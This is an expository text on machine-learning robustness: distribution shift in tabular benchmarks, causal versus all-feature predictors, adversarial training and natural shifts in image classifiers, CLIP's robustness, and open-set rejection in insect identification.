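DRO and group DRO (with the training environments as groups) did no better on average than ordinary training with the same type of network, which is the fair comparison. DRO's results in the new environment varied widely from task to task. On public health insurance, it scored 64.7 per cent and ordinary training scored 61.2. On high blood pressure, it scored 41.6 per cent, the same as a program that always answers "no", and ordinary training scored 58.3. Gardner and colleagues also combined group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no benefit.

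The shift gap is the change in accuracy from the training environments to the new one. For the standard methods, it ranged from about −1 percentage point for the income task to −34 for ASSISTments, in which the model predicts whether a student at a new school will answer a question correctly. The methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps, but only because they were less accurate in the training environments, so a small gap is not by itself a reason to choose a method.

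### Which kind of shift is it?

The gap tended to be larger in tasks where the share of "yes" labels changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. In the public insurance task, 22 per cent of people in the training environment have coverage, compared with 64 per cent in the new one. But methods built for label shift often reduced accuracy in both environments. Group DRO, with the two labels as its groups, scored 36.4 per cent in the new environment on this task, again the same as a program that always answers "no".

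Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rest of the gap comes more from covariate shift, a change in the inputs, than from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and label. Their evidence is weak because they measured concept shift by comparing a network's internal activations on the two sets of inputs, without using any labels from the new environment. If the labels changed but the inputs did not, this measure would stay at zero.

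Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023) came to the opposite conclusion with WhyShift, their collection of real shifts. In the five tabular datasets they studied, the most common kind was concept shift, a change in the relation between the recorded features and the label. Concept shift can happen because the mechanism behind the label has changed, which causal learning assumes it does not. It can also happen when every mechanism is stable but the table lacks a feature that matters. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more features that make the relation more stable.

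### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 14 of the TableShift tasks and added two, one on poverty and one on the use of medical care. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort each task's features. The diabetes task has 25 features, and its environments are racial groups.

| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
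|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | 4, namely education, past smoking, sex and marital status |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or affects the label but may also be affected by it, or plausibly affects it | The same 4 and 13 more, such as weight, diet, exercise and income |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | 6, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke |
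| Other | No plausible direct link | 2, namely the state and the year of the survey |

Weight is only arguably causal for diabetes, because obesity raises the risk but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Nastl and Hardt deliberately kept the causal group narrow, and they acknowledge that it may leave out real causes.

The study compared about 42,000 models trained on the causal features, the arguably causal features or all features. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last.

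The qualifier "up to statistical error" matters because some of these wins are ties. One task is to predict which children have high levels of lead in their blood. Every TableShift method that ran on it scored 92.0 per cent in the new environment, which is what a program would score by always answering "no". On diabetes, the best TableShift model beats such a program by less than a percentage point, so the choice of features can't make much difference to accuracy. It can make far more difference on the income task. The ranking also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight however rare one is.

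*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on some of the TableShift tasks, using the same sorting. Its averages, presented again at ICLR in 2026, indicate how much the choice of features matters. V-REx is a method related to IRM that penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Average accuracy in new environments (%) | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
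|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest helped XGBoost slightly but made three of the five methods slightly worse, so the evidence for using every feature is weaker than the evidence against using only those that are certain to be causal. Reddy and colleagues averaged each method's results over five random settings instead of tuning it, which may explain why their results differ from Nastl and Hardt's.

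The causal features did not make up for their lower accuracy by keeping it steady from one environment to the next. In seven of the 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt found a significantly smaller shift gap with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, and that was because the model predicted that every patient would survive. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

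### Why effects of the label help

Five of the tasks have anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

In the earlier medical example, a patient's temperature was a useful sign of severe illness until a drug held it at normal. High blood pressure could mislead in the same way if doctors in one environment treated it much more effectively than doctors in another. The benchmark results suggest that few such strong shifts occurred. In any racial group, a doctor who knows a patient's weight and habits still learns something from a high blood pressure reading.

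Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that search for causes or invariant relations automatically. They ran IRM and four similar methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. In TableShift, IRM's accuracy on diabetes and unemployment was exactly that of a constant guess, so it had found no useful relation on these tasks.

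Invariant causal prediction, which tests every set of features, identified a cause in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, a classic method that infers the causal graph by testing which features are independent of each other, found causes in four of 14. The only cause of diabetes it found was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt had classified as an effect. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

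To check whether errors in sorting the features could explain the result, Nastl and Hardt removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. ASSISTments was the only task where some smaller sets significantly outperformed the full set, and all of those sets lacked the feature for the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This feature almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the exception does not favour causal features. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the exception, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. A model may have had too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are.

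### How large the shift has to be

These results are consistent with the theory of causal prediction, which concerns the worst case. Under suitable assumptions, the causal predictor solves the DRO problem for an adversary who can intervene on the features without limit. The benchmark has one new environment per task, which was not chosen to maximise prediction error.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which one can calculate how large a shift has to be before causal features win. It is based on skin cancer, with two causes $X_1$ and $X_2$ and two symptoms $X_3$ and $X_4$:

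$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_4 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise}.$$

The two causes and all noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, both causes increase by $t$, and the first symptom increases by a further $t$ unrelated to the disease. For instance, a skin symptom may look different in people with a different skin tone. The mechanism behind the second symptom stays the same. A model trained on the old population has the following mean squared error in the new one.

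| Features used | Formula | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| Both causes | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first cause | $2 + t^2$ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The model with all four features beats the purely causal one until $t$ reaches about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise in the symptom. Nastl and Hardt found much the same in their own simulations. Using all features gave the best accuracy unless the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the label, in which case causal features were more accurate.

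The last row of the table may be the most relevant to the real tasks. A model that uses one cause and omits the other has the largest error at every shift. Its inputs don't reflect changes in the second cause, whereas the symptoms would have reflected part of them. A model with an incomplete list of causes is neither as accurate as one that uses every feature nor as stable as one that uses every cause, and a causal group of four or five features is probably incomplete.

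Strong shifts do occur outside benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt describe a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of death, so that doctors could treat them at home. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had followed a model trained on these data and sent asthma patients home, they would have removed the treatment that made the risk low. Using the model would therefore have changed the mechanism behind the outcome. The model could still be accurate at another hospital with the same admission policy, so a designer would need to know how treatment affects the outcome to spot the problem.

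Causal relations can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. A predictor that uses only the true causes would still fail if their effects differ in the new environment.

### Causes missing from the table

The diabetes data do not include age. Older people are more likely to have diabetes, so no selection from the 25 features can include all the causes. Older people are also more likely to have high blood pressure, so a model can use blood pressure as a rough substitute for age. In this way, a feature that is not a cause can make up for a cause missing from the data.

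Age is an example of a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the recorded features and the label. Reddy and colleagues argue that shifts in hidden confounders explain the benchmark results. When a confounder's distribution changes, the relation between the recorded causes and the label changes even though every mechanism stays the same, so the causal predictor is no longer invariant.

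They demonstrate this with simulated data in which a hidden variable $U$ influences a feature $X$ and the label $Y$, and the average of $U$ differs between environments. Within each environment, $Y$ rises with $X$. But environments with a higher average $X$ have a lower average $Y$, so a model trained on the pooled data learns that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. Models trained with IRM, V-REx and group DRO also learned the wrong direction. Giving the model summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of $X$, corrected the direction. Adding features that $U$ influences improved predictions further, even though these features do not affect $Y$.

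The evidence that this happens in the real tasks is less convincing. Reddy and colleagues report large concept shifts in eight TableShift tasks, measured by how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known. For seven tasks the estimate is around 2, which can't be right because a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders, such as state economic policies in a task about food stamps. The suggestions are plausible, but nobody measured these confounders.

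Reddy and colleagues derive a formula implying that a model should learn relations specific to each environment when a confounder shifts. However, the proof uses two inequalities that, by the chain rule for mutual information, can both hold only if they are equalities. The formula therefore covers only the special case in which knowing the environment makes the features neither more nor less informative about the label. The simulations and the missing age column do not depend on the formula, and they are enough to show that non-causal features can help in this way.

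Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation that is compatible with this one. If the environments differ only by covariate shift, the best possible predictor is the same in every environment, and a designer should approximate it as closely as possible. This assumption is more likely to be roughly true when a table contains more of the relevant features, because fewer of the differences between environments remain hidden.

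### A few labelled examples from the new environment

The models so far have had no labels from the environment in which they will work, but a hospital that adopts a model can often label a few dozen of its own cases. Kostin and colleagues study when causal knowledge helps linear regression, given plenty of old data and $n$ labelled examples from the new population.

The designer rarely knows which features have a stable relation to the label, but may be able to list candidate sets of features, $\mathcal{I}$. In the skin cancer example, a designer who isn't sure whether the second symptom has shifted would list the two causes alone, the two causes with that symptom, and all four features in case the shift is small. The designer trains one model per set on the old data, then uses the new examples to choose among the models.

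Let $\Delta$ be the margin, meaning the difference in error between the best candidate and the next best in the new population. Kostin and colleagues proved that the new examples are enough to match the best candidate if, up to constant factors,

$$\Delta \ \ge\ \frac{\log|\mathcal{I}|}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal{I}|$ is the number of candidates. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to $1/\Delta$, so a margin half as large requires twice as many. The length of the list matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. Going from 10 candidates to 100 doubles the requirement, and so does going from 100 to 10,000.

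Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 then calls for 10,000 examples instead of 100. The more economical procedure works as follows:

1. Split the new examples into two halves, and train a model from scratch on the first half.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of this new model. If none remains, use the new model.
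3. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted blend that does well on the second half.
4. Discard every candidate too far from the blend, and repeat from step 3 until no more drop out.

If every candidate on the list is bad, the second step still gives a result about as good as the designer would have got by ignoring the old data.

Kostin and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every algorithm, even with unlimited old data. If there are two candidates and fewer new examples than some constant divided by $\Delta$, then for any algorithm there is a pair of populations in which, with at least a fixed probability, the algorithm's error exceeds the lowest possible by at least $\Delta/8$. With so few new examples, no algorithm can reliably match a perfect predictor, even if the list contains one. They proved this limit for two candidates, and whether longer lists require more examples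 in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{I}|$ remains open.

In the skin cancer example, the difference in error between the models depends on the size of the shift. At $t = 4$, the model with all features has an error 1.6 higher than the model with both causes and the stable symptom, and a handful of labelled examples is enough to tell them apart. At $t = 1.2$, telling them apart takes hundreds of examples, but choosing the wrong one adds less than 0.01 to the error. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when a few labels are also enough to identify the better model.

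However, the guarantee requires somewhat more new examples than there are features, whatever the margin. That is realistic for the diabetes task, which has 25 features, but less so for the hospital mortality task, which has 7,491.

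## Training image classifiers against perturbations or on broader data

A researcher can sort the columns of a table into causes and effects, but not the pixels of an image. Engineers have mostly tried to make image classifiers more robust in two other ways. They train the network against an adversary who slightly alters every image, or they train it on more images from more varied sources.

### An adversary for every image

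A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an ordinarily trained network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a problem of robust optimisation. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $D$ for the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$, and $S$ for the set of permitted changes, their objective is

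$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Group DRO's adversary chooses one mix of groups for the whole dataset. This adversary changes each image separately and leaves the mix alone. Training alternates between two steps:

1. In the inner step, hold the network fixed and search, for each image in a batch, for the permitted change that raises the loss most.
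2. In the outer step, adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the changed images, using the original labels.

The perturbation radius limits how much the adversary can change an input. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and horses. Each photograph is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the usual radius lets the adversary change every number by up to 8. The number of permitted versions of a single photograph has thousands of digits, so no dataset could contain them all. Instead, the inner step searches for the worst version and uses the worst one it can find.

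If the loss on the worst permitted version of an image is low, no permitted change will make the network misclassify it. But the search for that version is approximate, both in the inner step of training and in any test. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0 per cent of the altered images correctly when the search took 7 steps and 45.8 per cent when it took 20. Accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst permitted changes.

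On unaltered images, the same network scored 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training needs large networks. The boundary between frogs and horses has to avoid a whole box of points around each photograph, which makes its shape more complicated. Small networks trained against a strong adversary gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

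### Progress on the leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published models by accuracy under a fixed set of four attacks. On its CIFAR-10 list, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78 per cent on unaltered images and 0.00 per cent under attack, while the leading network scores 93.68 and 73.71 per cent. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the best accuracy under attack is 59.68 per cent, with a perturbation radius of 4 instead of the 8 used for CIFAR-10.

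Some sources give a higher record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, credits MeanSparse with 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own table lists the same network at 73.10 per cent, in second place. The figures probably differ because Croce and colleagues accept outside evaluations with stronger attacks and want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

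Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading robust CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but they trained on 500 million samples, with about seven synthetic images for every real one. The usual inner search for adversarial perturbations makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

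They also asked how far more computing could take the method. Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, the loss in their model would be

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fitted to many training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrink the second, but $E$ remains. They estimate that it corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 90 per cent. Getting near that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the computing behind their own network. An extrapolation over such a distance is shaky, and a better training method would change it, but it makes brute force look unpromising.

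Accuracy may stop near 90 per cent because some altered images no longer clearly show what their labels name. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images that their network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full set is 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid in this sense. In 39 per cent of these, the alteration had led the network and most of the people to the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the invalid images make up 7 per cent of the test set, and a classifier that gives the original label for them is arguably wrong.

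### What the protection costs

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model only with earlier robust models, so they don't show how much accuracy on unperturbed images is lost. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. The last column below uses only the models for which he found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Limit on the change | Average accuracy, unaltered images (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) | Average loss of ordinary accuracy (points) |
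|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 per colour value | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4 per colour value | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The comparison matches the architecture but not the training data. About a quarter of the adversarially trained models in the first and third rows used additional data, so adversarial training may reduce performance more than those rows show. On ImageNet, only one of the 30 models used additional data.

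Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often somebody tampers with the inputs. RobustBench lists a ResNet-50 with ordinary training that scores 76.5 per cent on unaltered ImageNet photographs and zero under attack, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that scores 64.0 and 35.0 per cent. If every error is equally bad, the second network makes fewer errors only when an adversary alters more than about 26 per cent of the images. For the two CIFAR-10 networks with 94.78 and 93.68 per cent ordinary accuracy, the break-even point is about 1.5 per cent. Adversarial training is therefore easy to justify on a small, easy task with unlimited synthetic data, but on a harder task it is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent or do far more damage than ordinary mistakes.

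### Outside the radius

The radius is a poor stand-in for the set of changes that should not affect the answer, which is harder to define. It can include changes that alter what the picture shows, as in the invalid images, and it leaves out many changes that a person would ignore, such as a rotation. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier research found that shifting hue and saturation without changing brightness can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 per cent.

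Protection can end abruptly at the edge of the set of perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the radius passed that value. Training with a much larger radius does not solve the problem, because beyond 0.5 the adversary can turn every image the same grey, and no classifier could then tell the digits apart.

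The type of limit also matters. The second row of Bunzel's comparison limits the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A total limit of 0.5 allows the adversary to change a single value by half its range, which the limit of 8 per value forbids. But the total limit forbids changing all 3,072 values by 8 at once, which the per-value limit allows, because the total would be about 1.7. A guarantee under one limit therefore does not ensure robustness under the other.

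*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested this with 48 adversarially trained models and eight kinds of attack. Training with a limit on the change to each colour value failed to protect against other kinds of attack. Training with a limit on the total change worked better, and other forms of adversarial training barely improved on it. *Position* (2024), which calls for more work on unforeseen attacks, adds that there is little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will withstand.

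Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling more ordinary problems, such as fog. In a demonstration on RobustBench with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, the ordinarily trained network scored 74.4 per cent and three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0. Croce and colleagues point out that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of artificial damage to the image, so fog is an exception, but it would still matter to an engineer who trained a car's camera system this way.

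### From artificial damage to new photographs

A synthetic shift is made by modifying existing images, for example by using a program to add fog. In a natural shift, the photographs are unmodified but differ in who took them, where, and what they show. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to examine whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones.

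Their first problem was how to measure robustness. Suppose that model A scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 on new photographs, while model B scores 90 and 76. B is more accurate on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues compare each model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They took 78 models with ordinary training on ImageNet, plotted accuracy on the new photographs against accuracy on the standard test, and fitted a line $\beta$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that line:

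$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

A technique can raise $\rho$ and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers it less on the new photographs. They therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much more accurate the model is on the new photographs than the same model trained without the technique. A useful technique has to improve both $\rho$ and relative robustness.

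One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a second test set that three members of the team had earlier helped to collect in the same way as the original. People do about equally well on both sets, but the models were less accurate on the new one. Among the models without ordinary training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness to artificial damage such as noise and blur, and hardly at all (−0.05) with robustness to adversarial changes.

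The benefits of adversarial training did extend to natural shifts that resembled the artificial one. One test uses neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person, and counts a model as correct only if it classifies all of them correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on these datasets than the same network trained without it. The results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without adversarial training.

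### Why the two accuracies rise together

On ImageNetV2, the 78 ordinary models lie almost exactly on the line. Architectures from very different years all lose about as much accuracy as their standard accuracy predicts. The same pattern was weaker in the TableShift study, where the correlation was 0.81.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that both test sets contain easy and hard images, with 20 per cent hard images in the standard set and 30 per cent in the new one. A network that classifies 95 per cent of the easy images and 50 per cent of the hard ones correctly scores 86 per cent on the standard set and 81.5 per cent on the new one. A better network, with 98 and 70 per cent, scores 92.4 and 89.6 per cent. Whatever makes a network better at recognising objects helps on both sets. A network rises above the line only if it is unusually good at hard images for its overall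 accuracy. With 93 per cent of the easy images and 58 per cent of the hard ones correct, it would match the first network's 86 per cent on the standard set but score 82.5 per cent on the new one, one point higher than the first network.

This reasoning fails if the new environment reverses a feature that was useful before, as happened with colour in the coloured digits. The pattern also changes when someone selects test images that a particular model gets wrong. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it, while for stronger models each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Scores on such a test can exaggerate both how badly older models fail and how much newer ones have improved.

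Different training data can also move a model off the line. Of the techniques Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied datasets gave effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small and uneven. In the best case they report on ImageNetV2, a network trained with the help of 300 million additional images reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same images was slightly below the line.

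The amount of training data alone does not seem to determine robustness. Taori and colleagues trained some networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet and others on an eighth of its categories. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the same line. We would expect this if robustness depends on variety, because a random sample of ImageNet has the same kinds of photographs in the same proportions.

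### CLIP and the case for broader data

CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, brought much larger gains. It learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a written description of each category, so it needs no training on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and both scored 76.2 per cent on the standard ImageNet test. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1 per cent and the ResNet 64.3. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and the ResNet 32.6.

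CLIP was trained on more data than earlier models, and on different data, with captions instead of category labels and a different loss function. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). When they trained on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, the captions added no effective robustness. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other differences contributed little or nothing. This extends Taori and colleagues' result and supports broader data over any special objective.

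The test images and CLIP's training images both came from the web, so CLIP might have seen the test photographs or close copies during training. To check this, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are, then trained CLIP again (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023). Accuracy dropped on some tests but remained high overall, so near-copies cannot explain most of the gain.

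Their follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, presented in 2025, was less favourable to CLIP. It separated photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. A CLIP model trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions, so much of the original model's success came from having seen renditions in training. A sketch of a dog is outside ImageNet's distribution but well inside the web's. CLIP's score on sketches is real and useful, since users will send it sketches, but it is weak evidence of how it will do on kinds of image that the web does not contain.

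*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that CLIP models adapted to many new tasks, sometimes with near-perfect accuracy. But when a distribution shift was rare in CLIP's original training data, even a very mild version of it could cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy, larger than in models trained from scratch. Further training on that shift made the models significantly more robust in general.

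Multimodal models are now far larger than CLIP, and their training sets presumably include many shifts that were rare in 2021. Developers now seldom publish those training sets, so an outsider who finds that a new model no longer loses accuracy on ObjectNet can't easily tell whether it can handle unfamiliar viewpoints or was trained on ObjectNet.

### What more data cannot supply

Those who favour special objectives have two replies. The first is that no dataset covers events that have not happened yet. Dietterich's example, the Onewheel, was in nobody's training data before someone built it. This is true, but special objectives also need advance knowledge. Adversarial training handles unseen images within the perturbation radius, which collecting more photographs cannot do. However, a new vehicle on the road is not a small change in colour values, so adversarial training does not help with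 it.

The second reply is that the same spurious feature can appear everywhere in the data. Suppose an engineer on the pneumonia project that Nastl and Hardt describe collects records from a thousand more hospitals. If they all send asthma patients straight to intensive care, asthma will look like a good sign in the new records too, and the model will become more confident in a conclusion that could kill people if doctors acted on it.

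That argument is sound, but it counts against the rival methods too. IRM is designed to find relations that hold in every environment, and this one does. Group DRO would help if the average loss for asthma patients were high, but the model's predictions for them are accurate as long as the hospitals keep their policy. Correcting the error requires either knowing why the asthma patients survived or running an experiment that changes their treatment. The second reply therefore supports using causal knowledge, and it supports the special objectives only where the environments or groups happen to expose the feature.

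Training on broader data has worked better than adversarial training against natural shifts in photographs, but adversarial training is clearly the best defence against small, deliberate changes. With either method, the classifier will still do badly on some images, and engineers would at least like to know when this is happening.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled images. They applied the methods to 1,444 trained models, some of which started from CLIP, and to 29 datasets, including Waterbirds. One method uses the network's confidence. If the network is right on 80 per cent of held-back images, the engineer finds the confidence level that 80 per cent of those images exceed. If only 65 per cent of the new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65 per cent.

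Most of the methods ranked models well when the shift was synthetic, such as added noise or blur, but generally failed when it was natural. Blur tends to lower a network's confidence, which such methods can measure. A network that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water may misclassify a gull in a forest without any drop in confidence.

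## Rejecting insects a classifier was never taught

An estimate of accuracy over a batch of images does not show which images the classifier got wrong. To abstain on the right inputs, a system has to judge each one separately. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University ran into this problem when they tried to automate the counting of insects in streams.

The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys freshwater streams every year. Field workers collect specimens with a kicknet, and experts in a laboratory identify every stonefly, caddisfly and mayfly to at least genus level. The work is slow, but the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water.

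To train a computer vision system to identify freshwater insects, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxonomic groups, which cover most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest. The system identified about 90 per cent of specimens correctly. But a kicknet also brings up leaves, twigs, small stones, worms and insects from other groups. According to Dietterich, the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000. The test set contained only the 54 groups, so the 90 per cent figure did not measure how the system would handle anything else.

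### Why low confidence is a poor warning

The system had to give every image one of 54 names. In a neural network, the last step of the calculation makes this restriction explicit. The network computes a number $\ell_k$, called a logit, for each known category $k$, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2} + \dots + e^{\ell_K}}.$$

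The probabilities of the $K$ known categories always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

An obvious remedy is to reject any image for which the classifier's highest class probability is low. Dietterich's group tried this and got an equal error rate of more than 20 per cent. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than a fifth of the insects it had been taught and gave insect names to more than a fifth of everything else. At a rate of exactly 20 per cent, if a net brought up 300 insects from the 54 groups and 200 other objects, the system would accept 240 of the insects and 40 of the other objects. One in seven entries in the count would then be a leaf, a worm or something similar, even if the system never confused one insect with another. A decade later, Dietterich still described the problem as unsolved in *Machine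 Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to a known category, because it reflects the input's distance from the boundaries between those categories, not its distance from the training data. For example, a classifier might separate two insect species by length alone, one about 5 mm long and the other about 15 mm, with the boundary at 10 mm. An 11 mm insect would be a doubtful case, but the classifier would assign a 40 mm twig to the longer species with a higher probability than it gives any typical specimen, because the twig is much farther from the boundary.

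Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, adds an argument from information theory. Six bits of information are enough to specify which of 54 categories an image belongs to, so training can discard all other information in the image, including whatever would distinguish a mayfly from a twig.

### A gate in front of the classifier

Dietterich's group then experimented with a separate detector that screens each input before the classifier names it:

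1. Compute an anomaly score $A(x)$ for the input $x$.
2. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, reject the input as novel.
3. Otherwise, let the classifier name it.

A designer needs only images of known categories to set $\tau$ to limit false alarms. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, $\tau$ is the value that 5 per cent of the scores on held-back known images exceed. However, these images cannot be used to estimate how many novel objects will have scores above $\tau$.

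The group tested the gate on a standard dataset of letters. They trained the detector on only A and B, then checked whether it could tell new As and Bs from the letters C to Z. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the novel letters, it had to reject 50 per cent of the As and Bs, but it still did better than conformal prediction, another way of judging how far to trust a classification.

### How to score an input

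The gate is only as good as its anomaly score. One natural choice is the distance to the most similar training example. With $D$ for the training set and $d$ for a measure of distance, the nearest-neighbour score is

$$A(x) = \min_{x' \in D} d(x, x').$$

Averaging over several neighbours makes this score less sensitive to a single odd example. The local outlier factor (LOF) also divides by the distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours, so the same distance gives a higher score in a crowded region than in a sparse one.

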